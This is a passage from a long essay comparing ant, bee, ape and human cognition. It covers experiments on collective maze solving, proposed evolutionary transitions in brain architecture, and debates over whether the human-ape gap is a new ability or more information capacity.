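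In 2013, Takao Sasaki and colleagues tested whether such colonies choose nests better than single ants do. When two nests differed only slightly in quality, colonies were more likely than single ants to pick the better one. When the difference was large, single ants did better, because feedback sometimes committed the colony to the worse nest before enough scouts had found the other.

### Ants and people in the same maze

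A group's intelligence is hard to compare with an individual's because the two usually face different problems. Carrying a big load past obstacles is an exception, and ants and humans are almost the only animals that do it in groups. In *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans*, Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues (2025) gave both species the same puzzle of this kind, which was to move a T-shaped load through three chambers joined by two narrow slits. The T fits through only after an indirect series of turns, and the obvious first move, putting the long end in first, is wrong.

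The researchers built the maze in different sizes to suit the solvers. The ants were longhorn crazy ants, about 3 millimetres long, and they pulled because the load smelled of cat food and seemed worth taking home. Weizmann Institute's *Ants vs. Humans* (2024) gives the group sizes: one ant, about seven or about 80, and one person, six to nine or 26. The people held the load by handles that measured how hard each of them pulled. Some human groups could talk freely. Others could not speak or gesture, and wore surgical masks and sunglasses so that their faces gave nothing away. They could communicate only by pulling, as the ants did. (Ants also use scent, but it conveys nothing useful about the width of a door.)

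Very few single ants solved the puzzle. Groups of about seven solved it roughly half the time, and groups of about 80 always solved it if they had enough time, according to Giancotti's *My Notes on: When Ants Are Smarter Than People*, which quotes the paper at length. Giancotti also reports that, within 13 attempts, the puzzle was solved by about 60% of individual people, 17% of groups that could not talk and 75% of groups that could. The groups that could talk took much longer because they discussed the puzzle for tens of seconds before moving. The researchers' own summary, Weizmann Institute's *Collective problem solving ants vs. humans*, rates these groups as about equal to their average member and below their best one.

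The ants did better in larger groups because of the way they pull. In a computer model that matched their performance, an ant that has just taken hold of the load pulls towards the nest for about ten seconds, then pulls whichever way the load is already moving. In a group of seven, each newcomer supplies a large share of the force, so the load jerks about and gets stuck in dead ends. In a group of 80, one newcomer makes little difference, so the load keeps moving, and when it hits a wall it slides along until it reaches an opening. Dreyer and colleagues describe this persistence as a collective short-term memory. *Maximal response to a mechanical leader at critical group size* adds that ant teams pass from disordered to ordered motion as they grow. That looks like a threshold effect, with a sharp change in the ants' behavior but no change in their brains.

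Single ants still matter to the group. Ofer Feinerman, who leads the laboratory, says in CORDIS's *Collective cognition in ants augmented by individual consciousness* that collective motion carries a load over rough ground but would leave it stuck in a dead end if individual ants that know the way didn't pull it out.

Silent human groups failed because their members, though each understood the puzzle, had different plans and no way to discuss them. Everyone else went along with the direction in which most of the first few people pulled. This tended to be the most obvious move, which was usually wrong. Dreyer and colleagues conclude that simple minds benefit easily from working in larger groups, while complex ones need extensive communication to cooperate well.

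Some reports made the result sound like a victory for the ants. Nautilus' *The Collective Power of Ants* has the subtitle "A group of ants beats a group of humans at problem solving", but people did better than ants on average, and only the best ant groups beat the worst human solvers. In the same article, Feinerman says that one person solves the puzzle more easily than a big group of ants. The finding that people get worse in groups applies only to people who were forbidden to talk. The groups that could talk still lacked things a removal firm has, namely drawings, training, a foreman and a day to think the problem over.

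In 2026 the same laboratory reported a follow-up with loads shaped like an I, a T and an H, in five mazes of increasing difficulty. The researchers adjusted each load's weight to the number of ants, so that a large team would not win by strength alone. Scientific American reports that Asian weaver ants each pull harder in larger teams, while people tend to slacken. Groups of almost every size managed the easiest maze. iDNES.cz's *Mravenci potvrdili rčení víc hlav víc ví* reports that medium-sized groups did better than small ones with the T, and that only the largest had a big advantage with the H. This fits Sasaki's finding with nests that numbers help ants mainly when the problem is hard.

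Simple simulations also solved the easy mazes, and Feinerman told Popular Science that anyone could do the same by tilting the maze and shaking it until the load fell out. Solving an easy maze is therefore no evidence of thought. But no single setting of the simulations matched the ants on all five mazes, while the ants seemed to use the same rules throughout.

Crazy ants also clear small obstacles before a load arrives. *Ants engaged in cooperative food transport show anticipatory and nest-oriented clearing* describes experiments in which ants had to remove most of the 70 to 75 beads in a narrow corridor before a large piece of food could pass. A fresh scent mark near a bead is enough to make an ant start clearing, whether or not it knows anything about the load, so the behavior isn't necessarily planned, even though it may look that way.

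### Bumblebees and the two-step box

Some of the strongest recent claims about insect learning concern bumblebees, which belong to the same order as ants. *Bumblebees acquire alternative puzzle-box solutions via social learning* (Bridges, MaBouDi and colleagues, 2023) showed that bees copy the way a trained bee opens a box of sugar water. But some bees also opened the box without help, so copying only saved bees from having to discover the method themselves.

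Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024), in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, therefore made the box harder. A bee had to push a blue tab aside, for no reward, before it could push a red tab and reach the sugar. Three colonies had access to closed boxes for three hours a day, two for 12 days and the third for 24, and no bee opened one. The researchers could train demonstrators only by putting a temporary reward under the blue tab, and even then training took about two days. They then paired 15 untrained bees with trained ones for up to about 13 hours. Five of the 15 learned to open the box without ever receiving a reward for pushing the blue tab.

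Many researchers had thought that only humans could learn from others what they could not discover alone. But the paper contains a simpler explanation of what the bees did. Five bees had demonstrators that pushed the two tabs separately, and none of them learned. Ten had demonstrators that squeezed between the tabs in a single movement, which almost merges the two steps, and five of them learned. An observer that followed close behind went through the same gap and found sugar, so it may have learned by ordinary reward without understanding or imitating anything.

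Simple associations can also explain other cases of copying. In 2013 Erika Dawson and colleagues taught some bumblebees that the presence of other bees meant sugar, and others that it meant bitter quinine. When the bees later watched others on flowers of a certain colour, the first group preferred that colour and the second avoided it. The box experiment still matters because the five bees learned something that the control colonies never discovered. But the trick came from human trainers, and no bee improved on it, so the experiment shows at most one ingredient of cumulative culture, in which each generation adds to what the last one knew.

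### The insect or the colony

Writers who use the ant comparison switch between the insect and the colony without noticing. Hawking's anthill is a colony, while Urban's pupil, who could never grasp the simplest part of what we know, is a single ant. The two differ greatly in both performance and number of brain cells. A lone crazy ant almost never gets the T through the maze, while a group of 80 always does. Ten thousand harvester ants together have about 900 million brain cells, a dozen times the number of neurons in a mouse, though the ants can share information only through touches, tugs and scents.

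Comparing humans with a colony instead of a single ant narrows the gap, but the gap is still large. As far as anyone can tell, nothing in the colony represents the shape of the maze. The ants apply the same rules everywhere, and nothing in the colony detects when those rules don't suit the situation. Army ants that lose contact with the main column sometimes follow one another's scent in a circle until they die. The naturalist William Beebe described one such circle in Guyana that was about 370 metres around and took each ant two and a half hours to complete.

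Several abilities often thought to be uniquely human have weak counterparts in ants. An ant that leads a tandem run waits for its follower to catch up, which some biologists count as teaching. Leafcutter ants grow fungus for food on the leaves they collect. A scent trail is a kind of external memory, and the home vector is a record of something out of sight.

Other human abilities have no known counterpart in ants, even a weak one. Nobody has seen ants combine signals into new statements, as people do with words. If Reznikova and Ryabko are right, red wood ant scouts can report a route to food, but they can't ask about one or discuss whether to take it. There is also no evidence that ants look for explanations, or that they invent a rule for a problem their ancestors never met and pass it on. The lack of evidence may partly reflect how few experimenters have looked, and bees can learn to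 open a two-step box, so we can't be too confident that ants lack these abilities. But the history of farming suggests that the gap is real. Ants began to grow fungus tens of millions of years ago, and their methods have improved mainly through the evolution of the ants and the fungus. People have changed their methods many times since they began to farm about 12,000 years ago, because farmers could tell their children what had worked.

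## Changes of brain architecture between ants and humans

People may improve their farming faster than ants do because they have more neurons, or because their neurons connect differently. If only the number of neurons matters, ants and humans could lie on one slope. But if human brains work on a principle that ant brains lack, there is a step in architecture between them regardless of neuron count.

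The neuroscientist Andrew Barron and the philosophers Marta Halina and Colin Klein have made the most direct case for such steps in *Transitions in cognitive evolution* (2023). They argue that evolution has produced at least five types of nervous system, each with its own architecture.

### Control flow

They use "architecture" to mean the basic operations, representations, memory and control flow from which a brain builds everything it does. They emphasize control flow most, which is how information moves between the senses and the muscles, including whether a later stage can send its results back to an earlier one. A recipe that runs straight from the first line to the last has a simple control flow, while one that tells the cook to keep tasting the soup and adding salt until it is right contains a loop.

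Researchers can partly work out an animal's control flow by mapping the connections in its brain. In the nematode worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, information runs mostly one way, from sensing to movement. In the fruit fly, two-way loops link the brain's major systems. Barron and colleagues compare such differences to the difference between a machine with a fixed number of states and one with expandable memory, like the two bracket readers described earlier. This is only an analogy, since flies do not have expandable memory.

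### The five architectures

The hydra, a small freshwater relative of the jellyfish, has a **decentralised** architecture. It has no brain, only a net of neurons throughout its body, and signals pass locally from sensory cells to the cells that move it. One group of neurons pulls the animal into a ball, another makes it narrower, and another stretches it in response to light. Animals with nerve nets can learn to ignore a harmless touch or to react more strongly after a harmful one, and sea anemones can apparently learn simple associations. A nerve net has no centre for an injury to destroy, but it is poor at combining information from different parts of the body.

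Flatworms have a **centralised** architecture, with a simple brain in the head that receives signals from the main sense organs and sends commands down the body. This takes fewer connections than linking the sense organs directly to one another. Ten organs linked directly would need 45 connections, and an eleventh would add ten more, whereas linking ten organs to one centre takes ten connections, and an eleventh adds one. Because the signals meet in the brain, worms can learn about combinations of stimuli, generalise from one stimulus to similar ones, and learn that a cue matters only in a certain setting. The drawbacks are that damage to the centre affects the whole animal and that everything must pass through a bottleneck.

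Insects have a **recurrent** architecture, in which information runs backwards as well as forwards. Activity can keep circulating after a stimulus ends, which gives the insect a working memory and lets it connect events separated in time. Loops also give the brain a copy of its own commands. When a fly turns left, the whole scene sweeps to the right across its eyes, and the brain uses the copy to cancel that sweep and pick out what is really moving. Insects can also learn simple abstract relations. *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution* (Godfrey-Smith, 2018) describes bees that learned to choose the larger of two objects and then chose the larger of a new pair, even when the smaller one looked more like the object they had learned to choose.

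A network with loops can use fewer neurons, but it takes more time. For example, we can find the square root of 2 by starting with a guess of 1 and repeatedly averaging the guess with 2 divided by the guess. This gives 1.5, then about 1.417, then about 1.4142. A network with a loop can use the same circuit for every round, while a one-way network needs another copy for each. Networks with loops, called recurrent networks, are also harder to train.

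Vertebrates and cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses, have a **laminated** architecture, in which several recurrent systems work on the same information in parallel and influence one another. The name does not refer to visible layers, since birds have clusters of neurons where mammals have a layered cortex, but the architecture is probably equivalent. In mammals, loops between the cortex and a group of structures called the basal ganglia select a goal, while loops between the cortex and the cerebellum refine the movements needed to reach it. With practice, control of a movement shifts partly from the cortex to the cerebellum. A laminated brain can also predict the results of actions over several timescales at once. However, tasks that need the same representation interfere with each other, which limits how many things an animal can do at once.

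According to Barron and colleagues, humans have a **reflective** architecture. In computing, reflection is a program's ability to inspect and change its own code. A reflective brain can represent its own control flow and alter it to suit the task, so it can learn better methods as well as better answers. For example, someone who keeps losing track in mental arithmetic can decide to work from the largest digits down. Language makes such changes easy to pass on, since a short instruction like "check the mirror before you pull out" can teach a new routine. It also lets a group divide up a problem too complex for one person. Barron and colleagues name no drawback specific to reflection, though they note that the human brain uses 20% of the body's energy but makes up 2% of its mass. They add that ordinary computers can modify their own programs, so reflection alone does not make a machine intelligent.

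### Two transitions or one

Barron and colleagues don't place ants or chimpanzees individually, but we can infer where they belong. Ants are insects, so they have recurrent brains. Chimpanzees are vertebrates, so their brains are at least laminated. Ants are therefore two transitions away from humans, and chimpanzees are one away, or none if they also have some capacity for reflection.

This makes the ant comparison a much stronger claim than the chimpanzee comparison. If we take both literally as claims about architecture, an AI as far above us as we are above ants would need two further changes as large as lamination and reflection, while one as far above us as we are above chimpanzees would need one, or perhaps only more of what we already have. Urban used the two comparisons for machines at different heights on his staircase, and evidence for the lower machine doesn't also support the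 higher one.

However, the transitions give only an order, not a distance, and their number depends on how finely the author divides up the history. *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?* proposes 13 abilities that appeared at milestones on the way to humans. Our ancestors also did not pass through an insect stage, since the two lineages separated more than 500 million years ago. Coombs and Trestman (2025), in *Multi-trait convergent trends in the evolution of brains and cognition*, argue that vertebrates, cephalopods and the group that includes insects each evolved complex brains independently. Their account places insects, like us, among the animals with complex brains. But it measures overall complexity, and two equally complex brains could still have different architectures.

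### A step that behavior may not show

Barron and colleagues regard the evolution of cognition as "mostly incremental". A transition, in their sense, need not be sudden and may add no ability at first. They suggest that new architectures spread because they did an old job more efficiently. An animal whose brain acquired loops might have behaved exactly like its neighbours while using less energy. Its descendants could later evolve abilities, such as working memory, that its neighbours' descendants were largely unable to evolve.

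So even if the account is right about every transition, it does not predict a step in performance. These animals' abilities might have stayed the same while the architecture changed, then grown slowly over millions of years. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *The 5 Portals of Cognitive Evolution* (2023) misses this when it presents the paper, whose authors the foundation funded, as an alternative to "a gradual increase in cognitive complexity".

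The transitions can't be used to rank species either. Barron and colleagues call them "cumulative but not progressive", meaning each builds on earlier ones without making the animal better off. A nematode can survive damage that would cripple a more complex animal, and a honeybee learns its way around after a few short flights. A small, short-lived animal would gain little from a brain that took years to train.

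They also present their explanations only as possible accounts of how the changes happened, because brains do not fossilise. They explain how saving resources could have favoured the first three architectures, but give no similar explanation for lamination or reflection, the two changes that separate humans from ants.

### Why other lists put the steps elsewhere

Three other well-known lists divide the same history differently. The philosopher Daniel Dennett set out four kinds of creature in two books in the 1990s. The biologists Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka classify animals by how they learn, and in *Evolutionary transitions in learning and cognition* (2021) they define a cognitive system as one that can learn. John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry covered all of life in *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), which inspired much of this work.

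| List | What counts as a step | Steps in order |
|---|---|---|
| Barron and colleagues | A new brain architecture | Decentralised, centralised, recurrent, laminated, reflective |
| Dennett | A new way to generate and test solutions | Natural selection, trial and error, testing in the head, thinking with language and other social tools |
| Ginsburg and Jablonka | A new type of learning | Habituation and sensitisation, limited associative learning, unlimited associative learning, imagination, symbols and culture |
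| Maynard Smith and Szathmáry | A new kind of individual, or a new way to store and pass on information | Protocells, chromosomes, DNA, complex cells, sex, multicellular bodies, colonies, human societies with language |

Dennett described four kinds of creature. A Darwinian creature adapts only through natural selection, so a bad solution disappears when the creatures that have it die. A Skinnerian creature tries things and repeats what works. A Popperian creature can test an action in its head before trying it, and a Gregorian creature can use what others have worked out.

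Godfrey-Smith asks whether these kinds form a tower, in which each floor rests on the one below. He finds something like a tower near the bottom. In a 2013 survey of invertebrates, the animals that could learn from the results of their own actions could also learn that one event predicts another, while many animals could do only the second. He thinks the order breaks down higher up. Bees, for example, are good at abstraction, but an animal can be good at abstraction without understanding causes. An animal that has seen wind shake fruit from a tree may learn to expect fruit when the wind blows, while one that understands the cause could shake the branch itself. In 2014 Alex Taylor and colleagues gave New Caledonian crows a puzzle of this sort, and the crows failed it while two-year-old children succeeded.

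Learning from others does not belong on the top floor either. Godfrey-Smith points out that it is more widespread than testing actions in the head, and the finding that bumblebees can learn to open a box from a trained bee supports this. A species can therefore be ahead of another in one ability and behind it in a different one.

In Ginsburg and Jablonka's scheme, an animal with limited associative learning can link a simple stimulus to a response. An animal with unlimited associative learning can also learn about compound stimuli, such as a particular shape with a particular colour and smell, and can link events separated in time. *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness* (Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka, 2020) treats this ability as a marker of the change from non-conscious to conscious life. It appeared in both vertebrates and arthropods, which include insects, so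 the scheme does not separate the two groups where Barron and colleagues do. Ginsburg and Jablonka say there are "always grey areas around evolutionary transitions".

*How to Relate Major Transitions in Life and Cognition?* (Saberi, 2025) is the fullest direct response to Barron and colleagues. It argues that the two lists complement each other, since Barron and colleagues describe changes in the structure of nervous systems, while Ginsburg and Jablonka describe what those structures let animals learn. The two accounts still disagree about causes. Barron and colleagues think that wiring that used fewer resources came first and new kinds of learning followed. Ginsburg and Jablonka think that selection for better learning drove the changes in wiring. Saberi warns that Ginsburg and Jablonka's account may explain these changes by benefits that came only much later, but says this depends on whether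 early forms of the new learning were already useful.

The reason brain architecture changed matters for whether differences in intelligence are steps. If better learning drove the changes, architecture and performance probably improved together. If wiring that needed fewer resources drove them, the two could have improved millions of years apart.

Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's list differs more from the other lists, because most of its steps have nothing to do with intelligence. For example, ants have made the transition from solitary life to colonies, and chimpanzees have not. Language qualifies because it is a new way to pass on information, but it does not join separate individuals into a larger one, as the origin of multicellular bodies did. Theorists disagree about whether language belongs on the list, though not about what it does. Some, including the philosopher Samir Okasha, count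 only changes that create a new kind of individual, and so exclude language. Saberi agrees with them and suggests counting it as a transition in cognition instead.

### Miles's argument for a ceiling

In *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets*, the writer James Miles (2024) argues from Maynard Smith's treatment of language that human intelligence lies beyond a discontinuity and that natural selection can never produce anything smarter.

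His argument starts with group size. Wildebeest gather in tens of thousands because they don't have to cooperate to eat grass. Animals that do cooperate must limit cheating, and cleverer primates are better cheats, so their groups stay small. Baboon groups usually number up to a couple of hundred, and chimpanzee groups rarely exceed a hundred. But advanced thought needs large groups with a division of labour, in which each generation can build on the last. Intelligence therefore stays below a first ceiling unless a species finds a way to hold large groups together.

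On this view, humans broke through the first ceiling when their brains became complex enough for shared ideas to bind strangers into groups of thousands. But Miles thinks this also created a second ceiling. He argues that once culture holds groups together, natural selection has nothing left to act on and can't make anyone smarter. By this argument, intelligent aliens might have better technology than ours, but their minds would be about the same.

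The last step does not follow, because natural selection continues wherever inherited differences affect how many surviving children people have, and culture can create new selection pressures. For example, the ability to digest milk as an adult spread in several populations after people began to keep dairy animals. Selection might no longer favour higher intelligence, but that would depend on who had more children, and the existence of culture alone does not show it. Miles also reads more into Maynard Smith than the list of transitions supports. The list classifies language by how it passes on information and sets no limit on intelligence.

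Even if the argument worked, it would apply only to minds produced by natural selection. Engineers can try to improve a machine whether or not the improvement aids reproduction. Miles worries that an AI developed by imitating biology would lack human compassion, and he does not present the ceiling as protection from AI.

### Lists that end with humans

All four lists end with a step that only humans have taken. If the steps were chosen by looking back from human abilities, this result is circular, because humans are bound to have taken every step on a list made that way. A biologist who looked back from ants might end the list with colonies in which most workers leave reproduction to a queen, a step humans have not taken. In *Problems with major transitions*, the philosophers O'Malley and Powell mention in an aside the related worry that theories of this type encourage people to read evolution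 as an ascent.

Barron and colleagues criticise earlier lists of transitions for favouring whatever makes humans unique, so they define transitions by structure, without reference to human abilities. This works well for the worm and the fly, whose neural connections researchers have mapped, but much less well for reflection, where the evidence comes mainly from what people can do. Barron and colleagues place reflection mostly in the frontal lobes, which other apes also have, and they identify no circuit that is unique to humans. They also leave open whether reflection needs language or language needs reflection. If reflection needs language, people may learn much of their reflective ability, and their brains could still have the same architecture as a chimpanzee's.

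Later work supports the early transitions more than the late ones. Nejad Kourki (2025), in *Early transitions in the evolution of cognition*, adds a "transition zero" before the first neurons, when cells coordinated without specialised cells. Sponges, which have no neurons, still do this when chemical signals pass from cell to cell and their whole bodies contract in a slow "sneeze". Specialised cells such as neurons then made coordination faster, and later gathered into structures such as nerve cords and brains. These two changes closely match the decentralised and centralised architectures, but Nejad Kourki says that recurrence, lamination and reflection correspond "at best loosely" to gains in structural complexity. He does not examine those three in detail, so this is more a lack of support than a refutation.

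Even the early boundaries are uncertain. Nejad Kourki groups flatworms with animals whose nervous systems show little integration, while Barron and colleagues use a flatworm as their example of a centralised nervous system. Some jellyfish, which should be decentralised, have nerve rings and small sensory organs that bring neurons together.

Advanced abilities may also have evolved without new architectures. Lotem and Halpern (2025), in *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning of learning*, propose that evolution adjusted existing mechanisms for learning and for chunking, which means grouping small items into larger units. An animal that could form longer chunks might handle longer sequences with the same basic machinery. Nobody has yet mapped the connections in a human or chimpanzee brain in as much detail as those of the fly and the worm. Comparing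 such maps would help to test whether reflection has machinery of its own.

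## The gap between apes and humans: a new ability or more capacity

Researchers don't have a detailed map of either brain, so they judge what separates humans from apes mostly by what each can learn and do. Some think humans evolved a mental ability that no other animal has, which would be a step in architecture. Others think apes have the same abilities but humans have much more capacity for using them. A third group thinks humans are mainly better at learning from one another, in which case much of the gap is between human and ape societies rather than between individual brains.

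### Relations between relations

Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli make the broadest case for a new ability in *Darwin's mistake* (2008). They accept that many animals notice relations they can see, such as two objects looking alike. But they argue that only humans can compare one relation with another by the roles things play in it. Preschool children, for example, understand that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, even though a bird looks nothing like a dog. They think evolution added this ability to an older brain, and that analogy, map reading, and reasoning about hidden causes and other people's thoughts all depend on it.

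In the usual test for animals, the experimenter shows a pair such as AA and rewards the animal for choosing BB over CD. If the pair is EF, the right choice is GH rather than JJ. Apes, baboons and even pigeons have passed versions of this test. Penn and colleagues reply that an animal can pass without any idea of sameness, by choosing the display that looks about as varied as the first one.

An experiment by Joël Fagot and colleagues in 2001 supports this reply. Two baboons and two people learned to match arrays of 16 icons that were either all alike or all different. When the researchers cut the sample to two icons, the people did about as well as before, but the baboons fell to chance whenever the two icons differed. Entropy, a standard measure of variety, explains why. Identical icons have an entropy of 0 bits and 16 different icons have 4 bits, but two different icons have only 1 bit,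 which is much harder to tell from zero. People avoid this difficulty because they see two different icons as simply different, however low the entropy.

Baboons also seem to learn each kind of sameness separately. In another experiment that year, baboons had already learned to judge whether two objects looked the same, and to sort objects into food and non-food. They still needed an average of 14,576 more trials to reach 80% accuracy at judging whether two new objects belonged to the same category.

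The best evidence on the other side came from Sarah, a chimpanzee who had learned to use plastic tokens as symbols. In 1981 her trainers reported that she understood that a padlock is to a key as a tin can is to a can opener. Nobody has replicated this. When researchers later tested her on analogies between geometric shapes, she seemed to count how many features changed within each pair and ignore which features they were. For example, she treated a change of colour and shape as equivalent to a change of size and shading.

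Some critics accept the gap but doubt the explanation. Gentner and Christie (2008) argue that an inborn talent for relations and a system of symbols strengthen each other, and that neither is enough alone. Lupyan (2008), in *Taking symbols for granted*, asks whether symbols that people learn from outside produce the whole difference. Studies of chimpanzees give this idea some support, since chimpanzees do better on relational tests after learning tokens for "same" and "different".

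### Recursion, mental programs and memory for order

In 2002 Marc Hauser, Noam Chomsky and Tecumseh Fitch proposed that recursion may be the only part of language that is unique to humans. A recursive operation can work on its own output. An English speaker can put "It is raining" inside "Mary thinks that it is raining", then put that inside a longer sentence, and so on, so there is no longest sentence.

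Researchers have used brackets on a screen to test whether animals can nest one pair of symbols inside another. The subject learns to touch the symbols in two nested orders, { } and { [ ] }, and then has to order a new set of round and square brackets. A subject that had only learned to touch opening brackets before closing ones would produce the nested order ( [ ] ) and the crossed order ( [ ) ] equally often. In 2020 Stephen Ferrigno and colleagues reported that American adults and children, and adults from an indigenous Amazonian group, tended to produce nested orders. Macaques did so only after extra training. Two years later Diana Liao and colleagues found that two crows produced nested orders about 40% of the time without the extra training.

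The psychologist Arnaud Rey and colleagues think simple association can explain such results. An animal that has learned which brackets pair up and has just touched ( and then [ remembers [ better, so it touches ] first and ) last. This produces a nested order even if the animal doesn't understand nesting. Baboons that had learned only pairs of shapes also preferred the nested order. Liao and colleagues replied that their crows also handled three pairs of brackets, but recency could produce that result too.

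Human recursion is also quite limited. Most people get lost in "The senator the chef the mouse saw attacked laughed", which has only two levels of embedding. The grammatical rule allows any number of levels, but speakers have limited memory, and a machine with a fixed number of states could match what they actually manage.

Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues (2022) extend the idea beyond language, proposing that humans store patterns as short mental programs built from symbols. For example, a person can remember "abbabbabb" as "a, then b twice, three times over", and the instruction hardly grows if the sequence runs to 300 letters. Their main experiment used 11 kinds of four-sided figure, from squares to completely irregular shapes. Subjects saw six figures and had to find the one with a corner out of place. People did much better when the other five were regular, and this held for young children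 and for Himba adults in Namibia with little schooling. Regularity made little difference to how well baboons did. A square takes only a few instructions to describe, so we would expect these results if people use programs and baboons compare images.

Magnus Enquist, Stefano Ghirlanda and Johan Lind propose a simpler explanation, that humans remember the order of events and other animals mostly don't. On their account, an animal keeps a fading trace of each recent event, so it knows what happened recently but not reliably what came first. Language, planning and following instructions all depend on order. In 2017 they analysed 108 experiments on 14 species. In one comparison, humans distinguished sequences almost perfectly after ten trials, whereas rats needed thousands of trials to get above 50% with sequences of three items. Many songbirds remember long sequences very well, but only in their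 own species' song.

These four proposals can't all be right about which single ability made us human. The abilities also overlap, since nesting is a relation between relations, and a program for a sequence has to preserve the sequence's order. So people might do well on all these tests for a single, more general reason.

### The case for more capacity

Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, propose that human intelligence arose from genetic changes that increased information capacity throughout the brain, without adding a special faculty for language, analogy or anything else. By information capacity they mean how much information a mind can store and pass between its parts in a given time. They derive three predictions: other animals should partly succeed at tasks supposedly unique to humans, species should differ measurably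 on very simple tasks, and small increases in capacity should sometimes produce new abilities.

For the first prediction, they cite crows that pass relational matching tests and a bonobo named Kanzi that followed new spoken requests. Kanzi could tell "Put some water in the coke" from a request to put coke in the water, but had trouble with requests to fetch two things, such as peas and sweet potatoes. His difficulty looks more like limited memory than a total lack of grammar.

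Cantlon and Piantadosi also cite a puzzle box with three stages, and write that chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys could learn two stages but only children learned all three. The original results are slightly different. *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture* (Dean, Kendal and colleagues, 2012) describes a box where an animal could slide a door for a piece of carrot, press a button and slide the door further for apple, then turn a dial and slide it further still for a grape. Children received increasingly attractive stickers instead. After 30 hours, four of 33 chimpanzees had reached the second stage and one had reached the third. Two capuchins reached the second stage in 53 hours, and none reached the third. Fifteen of 35 children aged three and four reached the third stage in two and a half hours. The one chimpanzee's success supports Cantlon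 and Piantadosi's theory, which predicts rare successes rather than none.

For the second prediction, they collect results from tasks that involve no language, analogy or social skill. These are some of the clearest:

| Task | Other animals | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to pick the odd one out of three objects, to 90% accuracy | Monkeys: 3,508 trials; chimpanzees: 2,208 | Ages three to five: 203 trials; age six: 96 |
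| Telling sequences apart, to 90% accuracy | Macaques: 400 trials | 30 trials |
| Memorising pictures | Pigeons: 1,000 in 700 sessions; baboons: 3,500 to 5,000 in three to five years | More than 2,500 in about five hours |
| Repeating a series of locations | Baboons: three or four | Up to six |

The gap varies by task. After a year of practice at remembering where numerals had flashed on a screen, chimpanzees performed within the human range with five numerals. With six, they scored 65% and humans scored 80%. Children in the first comparison had words to help them, so the figures don't measure inborn capacity alone. But it would be strange for humans to learn such arbitrary tasks so much faster if our only advantage were a faculty for grammar or for inferring what others think.

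### One more slot

The third prediction matters most for the question of steps, and Cantlon and Piantadosi illustrate it with the sequence ABAB. Nothing has repeated after AB, and after ABA the next item could still be anything. Only the fourth item completes a second AB and shows that the unit repeats. A mind that can hold just three items in memory can't hold both units at once, so it can only memorise fragments. If it can hold a fourth, it can find the rule and apply it to CDCD.

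An extra slot allows more patterns of same and different items. Three items can form five patterns (AAA, AAB, ABA, ABB and ABC), while four can form 15. Three of the 15 (AABB, ABAB and ABBA) consist of two matching pairs, which require four items. The analogy of bird and nest with dog and doghouse also has four parts. So the ability that Penn and colleagues regard as new could be what a mind gains from one more slot. If no amount of training could teach the rule to a mind with three slots, that mind would differ in kind from one with four, even though the number of slots is a matter of degree.

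But the example depends on how the animal does the task. An animal could follow ABABAB by comparing each item with the one two places earlier, which takes only three slots. This shortcut fails with ABBA, where the fourth item has to match the first, so ABBA is a better example. Another problem is that the baboons in the table could repeat three or four locations, so some are already at the threshold. Cantlon and Piantadosi are also vague about when children cross the threshold. They cite work that puts relations with four parts at age 11, but suggest elsewhere that children can handle rules across four items between ages three and five.

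A computer model that searches for the shortest program that reproduces a sequence made the argument more general. For short sequences, no program was shorter than the sequence itself, so even an ideal learner would do best to memorise it. Patterns became worth finding only when the model could hold more than four or five items.

They add two results from the mathematics of computing. If a computer reads an input of n symbols and its memory grows more slowly than log(log(n)), it can do only what a machine with a fixed number of states can do. For a million symbols, log(log(n)) is only about 4 in base 2. The other result, the space hierarchy theorem, shows that computers with sufficiently more memory can solve problems that those with less cannot. By contrast, giving a standard theoretical computer a second tape to write on doesn't let it solve any new problems.

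But both theorems are about how memory grows as the input gets longer, and a brain's memory doesn't grow with its input. Ape and human brains both have fixed memory, like the bracket readers with ten states and a billion states, so the theorems don't put them in different classes. People get memory that grows with the problem mainly by writing things down. Cantlon and Piantadosi describe writing as a way to extend information capacity, so part of our capacity is outside our heads.

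Machine learning offers less direct evidence for the capacity view. As neural networks grow, they improve smoothly at some tasks, while at others they score near zero until they are very large. In speech recognition, chess and vision, general methods with more computing power eventually beat systems that experts had built around their knowledge of the task. This shows that more capacity can produce abilities that people once thought needed a special design. Evolution may not have taken the same route, though, and the large networks still needed an architecture that could make use of their size.

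### A scaled-up primate brain

In 2009, the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues reported that the human brain has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size. *Toward the quantification of cognition* (Granger, 2020) describes equations that predict the size of each brain region from the size of the whole brain. They account for more than 99% of the variation among apes and humans. Even the regions that take up a much larger share of the human brain are as large as the equations predict.

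This fits the capacity theory well, because evolution can enlarge the whole cortex by letting neurons form for longer before birth. But size is a poor guide to wiring, and a small change in connections might not alter the volume of any region. Granger accepts that the human brain is a predictable enlargement but places human language in a different class of computation. In Granger's analysis, other animals can compute no more than a machine with a stack, a memory in which only the most recently added item can be reached, while human grammar needs stacks inside stacks. If that is right, a smooth increase in size produced a jump in what the brain can compute.

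The theory's biggest weakness is that nobody can yet measure information capacity directly. The number of neurons is a poor substitute, as the pilot whale's neocortex shows. If researchers instead infer capacity from an animal's performance on difficult tasks, they can't then use capacity to explain that performance. Cantlon and Piantadosi acknowledge this and suggest several measures, such as how accurately a subject predicts the next item in a sequence.

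The baboons' results with the icons are also a problem for the theory. If the number of items were the only obstacle, the baboons should have found two icons easier than 16, but they found them harder. A defender of the theory can reasonably reply that comparing two relations was too much for them, so they fell back on judging variety. But that behavior would also fit animals that lack the ability altogether.

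### Toddlers, apes and learning from others

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested the third explanation, that humans are specialised for learning from others. They reasoned that if humans simply had more general intelligence, toddlers should beat apes by similar margins on all kinds of task. If humans are specialised for absorbing culture, toddlers should lead mainly on social tasks, since they have not yet absorbed much.

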